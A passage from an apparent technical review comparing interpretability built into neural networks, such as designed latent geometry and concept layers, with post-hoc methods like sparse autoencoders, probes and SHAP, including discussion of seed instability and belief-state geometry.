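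Rotating a latent vector in the disc model and decoding it tests how the decoder uses the angle, but not what the encoder responds to. Finding out whether the encoder tracks the disc or its shadow would require moving the lamp or editing the shadow out of the pictures.

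## Comparing designed geometry with post-hoc methods

A latent space that passes all the tests in the previous section may still not have been worth designing. If a post-hoc method could read the same states equally well from an ordinary network, the geometric constraint was unnecessary and may have made the network worse at its task. We have to compare the two approaches directly to find out.

### A fair comparison

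For the disc pictures, we could train two autoencoders that differ only in the geometric constraint, with the same pictures, number of latent coordinates and training steps, and repeat this with ten seeds. We would then apply every post-hoc method to both networks in each pair. If a probe works better on the constrained network than on the ordinary one, the constraint has made the state easier to read in general. If a probe on the ordinary network does as well as the anchor angle, the constraint hasn't helped.

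Both approaches should also get the same number of labels. Suppose 20 pictures come with known horizontal positions. If the anchor angle changes evenly with position, converting one to the other takes only a slope and a starting value, and 20 labels are plenty. A linear probe on 64 latent coordinates has 65 adjustable numbers, so it can usually fit 20 labels perfectly even if they are random. With 10,000 labels the probe would probably be more accurate, because it can use all 64 coordinates. The comparison should therefore plot error against the number of labels, including those used to choose an anchor, tune a regulariser or pick the best run.

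The comparison needs four separate scores, because an average could hide a serious failure on one of them. We measure agreement with the true positions and stability over seeds as already described, with the same controls. For causal effect, we make changes of equal relative size in both latent spaces and measure how far the decoded disc moves and whether its brightness also changes. Lost task performance is the designed network's reconstruction error minus its twin's.

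### What the rival methods measure

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels, but its first component may track the room light if that varies more than the disc's position. A linear probe, which needs labels, can find the position even in a direction with little variance.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It computes

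z = ReLU(xW), x ≈ zD,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is the encoder's matrix and each row of D is a dictionary direction of length one. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of z at zero. A common version, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries. Each direction, together with its entry in z, is called a feature.

Training an SAE takes no labels, but naming its features takes outside knowledge. People or language models usually name a feature from the texts that activate it, and these names can be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested supposed reasoning features by inserting selected tokens into text without reasoning. With the most effective insertion for each feature, the average activation in one Gemma-3 model rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. The corresponding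 medians were further apart, at 69 and 144. Even so, some of these features may respond mainly to particular words.

SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) divides one output of a model among its inputs. Each input's share is the average amount it changes the output when added, over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two inputs, 2 with only the first, 4 with only the second and 10 with both. The first input adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4. The second input's share is 6. SHAP can show which pixels influenced an estimate of the disc's position, but not whether latent angles match distances between discs.

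SHAP can still be useful alongside a designed latent space. Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, encoded small patches of a lead titanate film with the same kind of rotationally invariant autoencoder that Ignatans and colleagues had used. They trained another network to predict the film's electrical properties from the latents. SHAP showed that predictions of one property, the bias voltage, depended most on latents that changed slowly across the film. To work out what the latents meant, the researchers mapped them onto the film and compared them with its known domains.

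### The case for building explanations in

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-hoc methods look for human-understandable variables that ordinary training never created. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the network computes them from such variables. The researchers work for Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable models, and their main example is the company's own model, Steerling-8B.

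Steerling-8B has a layer of named concepts between its transformer and its final output. The score of each possible next token is then a sum,

score = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + ρ,

where each φ is one concept's contribution and ρ is the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "goal" scores 2.8, with 2.0 from "sport", 0.5 from "law" and 0.3 left over. Removing "sport" lowers the score to exactly 0.8, so the explanation correctly predicts the effect of the change.

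The guarantee covers only the last step, since the sum does not show how the transformer computed 2.0 for "sport". A variable's name can also be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" variable that carries hidden information about gender. They say that their definition of inherent interpretability covers specified questions, and that meeting it does not make the whole network transparent.

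They make a similar argument about SHAP and other methods that remove inputs. These methods must replace what they remove, and an arbitrary replacement may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Steerling-8B trains on text with masked tokens, so masking a token later produces an input similar to its training data.

Their deeper objection is that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations. If every disc picture includes a shadow, one network may locate the disc from the disc itself and another from the shadow. A post-hoc method could describe each network correctly and still produce explanations that disagree. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues for the separate claim that post-hoc attributions do not identify the quantities they are supposed to measure.

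Before training, designed methods can fix the list of concepts and the rule for adding up their contributions. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but the explanations can still disagree. For example, a second run could give "goal" the same score of 2.8, with 0.5 from "sport" and 2.0 from "law". Measuring how much the contributions vary between runs requires retraining the model.

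The evidence on how the concept layer affects performance is encouraging. Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as the models scaled. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The models with concept layers also became more interpretable with scale by the paper's measures, though one of those measures is how accurately the model predicts concepts, which concept-layer training normally rewards directly.

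Steerling-8B relies on labels. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model is therefore much stronger evidence for designing interpretability in general than for doing so through geometry without labels.

### Replies to the case for design

A method applied after training can also give a unique answer. Syrota and colleagues compute geodesic distances in a trained model, and these distances are identifiable if the decoder meets the method's assumptions. But many pretrained networks have no suitable decoder, so in practice the method may also depend on choices made before training.

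A constraint can slow training and barely change the measures of interpretability, as in GeoLAN. It can also produce a structure that the designer assumed but the data lacks, as when a regulariser spreads latent vectors around a circle even though no state is circular.

Post-hoc methods also impose a geometry. PCA always returns perpendicular axes, and an SAE always returns a dictionary of directions. But if that geometry is wrong, the network is unchanged and someone can try another method on it, whereas correcting a wrong constraint imposed during training means training again. This seems to me the best practical argument for post-hoc methods, especially with large models that few people can afford to retrain.

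### Why sparse autoencoders vary with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random seeds. The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the average cosine similarity between partners as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder and once for the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

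Only 42% of the features were shared. SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more seeds increased the share of matched features slowly, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses features that a person would find meaningful.

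Larger dictionaries and more features active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an older sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations' sizes, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the loss, which has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries.

Two different dictionaries can fit the arrow pictures equally well. Suppose the pictures' latent vectors form a circle of radius one, and an SAE has three directions but can use only one at a time. Directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees give an average squared error of about 0.29, and directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees give the same error. Matched directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so the rule above would find no shared features even though both dictionaries describe the same circle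 in the same plane.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that this kind of freedom explains some of the instability. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues provide evidence for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained SAE, and found that stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually, but they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. In an artificial model with known features, SAEs could recover such a subspace even when the individual directions within it were not identifiable.

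Matching single features therefore understates the stability of SAEs if the claim is about a subspace. It is the right test if someone intends to name each feature and rely on the name. A fair comparison should report scores for both single features and subspaces.

### Tying directions to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, made SAEs more stable by restricting their directions. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, whereas an ordinary SAE's directions can point anywhere. This rules out directions unrelated to the data.

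Using every activation would be impractical, so the researchers first grouped them into 32,000 clusters and averaged within each cluster. If the rows of C are these averages, the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ,

where W contains the weights and Λ is a small correction with a limited size. Without Λ, the averages may leave out extreme points that the SAE needs for good reconstruction. The version with the correction is called a relaxed archetypal SAE.

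The table gives results for DINOv2, a vision model, with dictionaries of 2,000 directions. Stability is the average cosine between matched directions from different runs. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its directions from data.

| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with the older sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
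| relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is almost as stable as convex NMF and reconstructs the activations about as well as TopK. A stability of 0.54 is harder to interpret because it is an average. It could mean that roughly half the concepts survive a change of seed, which is how Fel and colleagues interpret a value near 0.5, or that every direction moved by 57 degrees.

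Some of the improvement may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, W starts as an identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each direction begins at one of the cluster averages, and runs that use the same averages would start with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem in another study that matched features between SAEs that had all started from the same seed. To test this, one could start the archetypal weights at random, or give ordinary SAEs a shared starting dictionary.

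Fel and colleagues also tested whether their method recovers known objects. They made collages of four objects each, passed them through a vision model and looked for one feature per object that indicated whether the object was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 80% for PCA, 81% for TopK and 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The objects came from collections of 9 to 20, and in a collection of 20, a feature that never activates is right 80% of the time because each collage leaves out 16 objects. The PCA and TopK scores are therefore less impressive than they look, but the archetypal score is well above this baseline. All these tests used vision models, so they don't show whether the method would work as well for language.

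### Curves broken into pieces

An SAE's basic unit is a straight direction, but many states form curves. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of directions acts as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, different features cover different stretches, as with the three arrow directions. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches.

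The first test of SAEs used artificial vectors, each the sum of points from a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE captured the shapes best when it used about four features at a time. With fewer active features the shapes shattered, and with more they became diluted.

The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs needed many more features to reconstruct a curve than the number of dimensions it occupied, which indicates dilution. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some features that responded to the final digit and others that responded to the decade. Someone examining these features one by one could easily miss that the years form a single curve.

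PCA revealed the curves more clearly and needed only a few components. However, the researchers had written sentences that varied mainly in one chosen concept, such as temperature or the day of the week. PCA used no labels, but the choice of sentences determined what it found. In ordinary text, the same curve would be mixed with everything else that varies.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for curves without choosing a concept first, by grouping features according to whether they tended to activate together or exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The cosine between feature directions did not predict these groups well. Features for neighbouring stretches of a curve don't have to point in similar directions, so the angle between two SAE features can't be treated as the distance between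 two states.

Bhalla and colleagues call post-hoc recovery "a workaround, not a solution", because features that respond to several things blur the groups. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire says it is developing architectures specifically for finding such curves.

### Searching for belief states

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a hidden state that changes at random. An ideal predictor of the sequence can't observe this state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. This list of probabilities is its belief state.

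When there are three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and equal probabilities at the centre. The three probabilities are the point's barycentric coordinates, which work like the archetype weights described earlier. If the predictor starts at the centre and the next symbol is one that the three states produce with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its belief moves to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), before allowing for any change of state. Earlier studies found such triangles in transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models.

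*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) uses a post-hoc method to look for belief geometries. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on a network's activations, groups features whose directions lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, and fits a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent to each group.

He tested the method on a small transformer trained on sequences from five independent hidden sources, three of which were three-state hidden Markov models. Every token combined information from all five. The method found a separate group of features for each source. Linear predictions of the true belief states from these groups had R² values between 0.31 and 0.89, averaging 0.61. This is good evidence that the method can find unlabelled states, but the figures come from the best of many settings, and in a network with unknown states the true beliefs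 wouldn't be available to choose the setting.

Levinson used DeepMind's public SAE for the pretrained language model Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 groups of features with a suitable shape. But a triangle can appear even if the network has no belief state, because three features that respond to different kinds of text may form its corners. He therefore tested whether the barycentric coordinates predicted the next token better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both regions. For comparison, he made groups of random features and kept the three that had a similar shape. None of these passed according to the results table, although one did according to its caption.

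Three random control groups are too few to support a firm conclusion. With five of the 16 groups passing, all three random groups would fail by chance about 29% of the time if real and random groups were equally likely to pass. The test also favours the triangle, because it provides two independent numbers and a single feature provides only one. Two unrelated features could predict better together than either does alone, even if they don't represent a belief. Levinson raises a similar possibility for the group with the strongest result, which combines 26 features and has no clear interpretation. Comparing the triangle with the best pair of features would be fairer.

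The causal evidence is even weaker. Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner and asked another language model whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The best group, which seemed to represent grammatical person, scored 0.42, but a random group scored 0.36. He calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require texts with known hidden states.

### Finding a feature by asking a question

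LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, put the same question before every input and record how it shifts the activations. If p is the name of an object and Q asks whether it can be found in a desert, the shift is

m(Q, p) − m(p),

where m is the activation vector at the last token of the final layer.

They call the method unsupervised because it uses no dataset labels. But a person writes the question, and the model's yes-or-no answer serves as the label for most of the analysis. In the test with 80 objects, a classifier trained on these answers predicted the answer for an object left out of training. For the desert question in Gemma-2-9B, using the shift instead of the plain activation raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.96. The researchers tried eight ways of computing the features and reported the best for each case, so the gain is probably somewhat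 overstated.

Labels made steering much more effective. Steering with the average shift, which uses no labels, changed the model's verdict on at most 2 of 12 neutral objects. Steering with the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" objects, which requires labels, changed it on 11 or 12.

The angles also differed between models. One question described a man who had ridden a desert animal in Egypt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for this question was almost perpendicular to the direction for "desert", with a cosine of −0.04. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine was 0.47 (about 62 degrees). Each direction worked in its own model, but the angle between two questions' directions could not be used as a general measure of how closely the questions are related.

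### Partial comparisons

Existing experiments cover parts of the protocol. Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without a constraint, which is the right way to measure how much it reduces performance, but their concepts have labels. Fel and colleagues compared PCA and several kinds of SAE on the same known objects, but they tested only post-hoc methods.

In Zela and colleagues' maze experiments, anchor angles clearly separated path cells from empty ones only in the spherical network. But the Euclidean network's linear readout solved 87% of the test mazes, so a linear probe with enough labels could find the path there too. The sphere's advantage is that its angles may reveal the path with few or no labels. Measuring this advantage would require comparing the two approaches with the same number of labels.

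Sparse Concept Anchoring would be an easy place to start, because its networks are tiny and take very little computation to train. One could train Fraser and Wielopolski's autoencoder without the anchor, average the latent vectors of the examples that carried the 83 red labels, and remove the direction of that average instead of the anchored direction. Comparing the two methods' errors for red and for every other colour over 60 seeds would show what the anchor adds.
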